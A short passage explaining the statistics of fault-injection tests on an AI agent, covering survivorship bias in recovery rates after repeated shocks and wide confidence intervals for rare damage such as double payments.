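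The recovery rate was 60% after the first shock (six of ten runs) and 67% after the second (four of six), but this increase does not show that the agent learned from the first shock. Only the six runs that recovered the first time faced the second shock, so the test had already removed the weakest cases. If those six runs could always handle this fault, all six should have recovered again, and the two new failures would suggest that the first shock had weakened the agent. With so few runs, chance could also explain the result.

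Ten runs provide even less information about rare damage. A double payment in one run out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. With none in ten, the 95% interval would still have reached 28%. A company that cares most about double payments therefore needs far more runs than one that only wants a rough estimate of recovery time.
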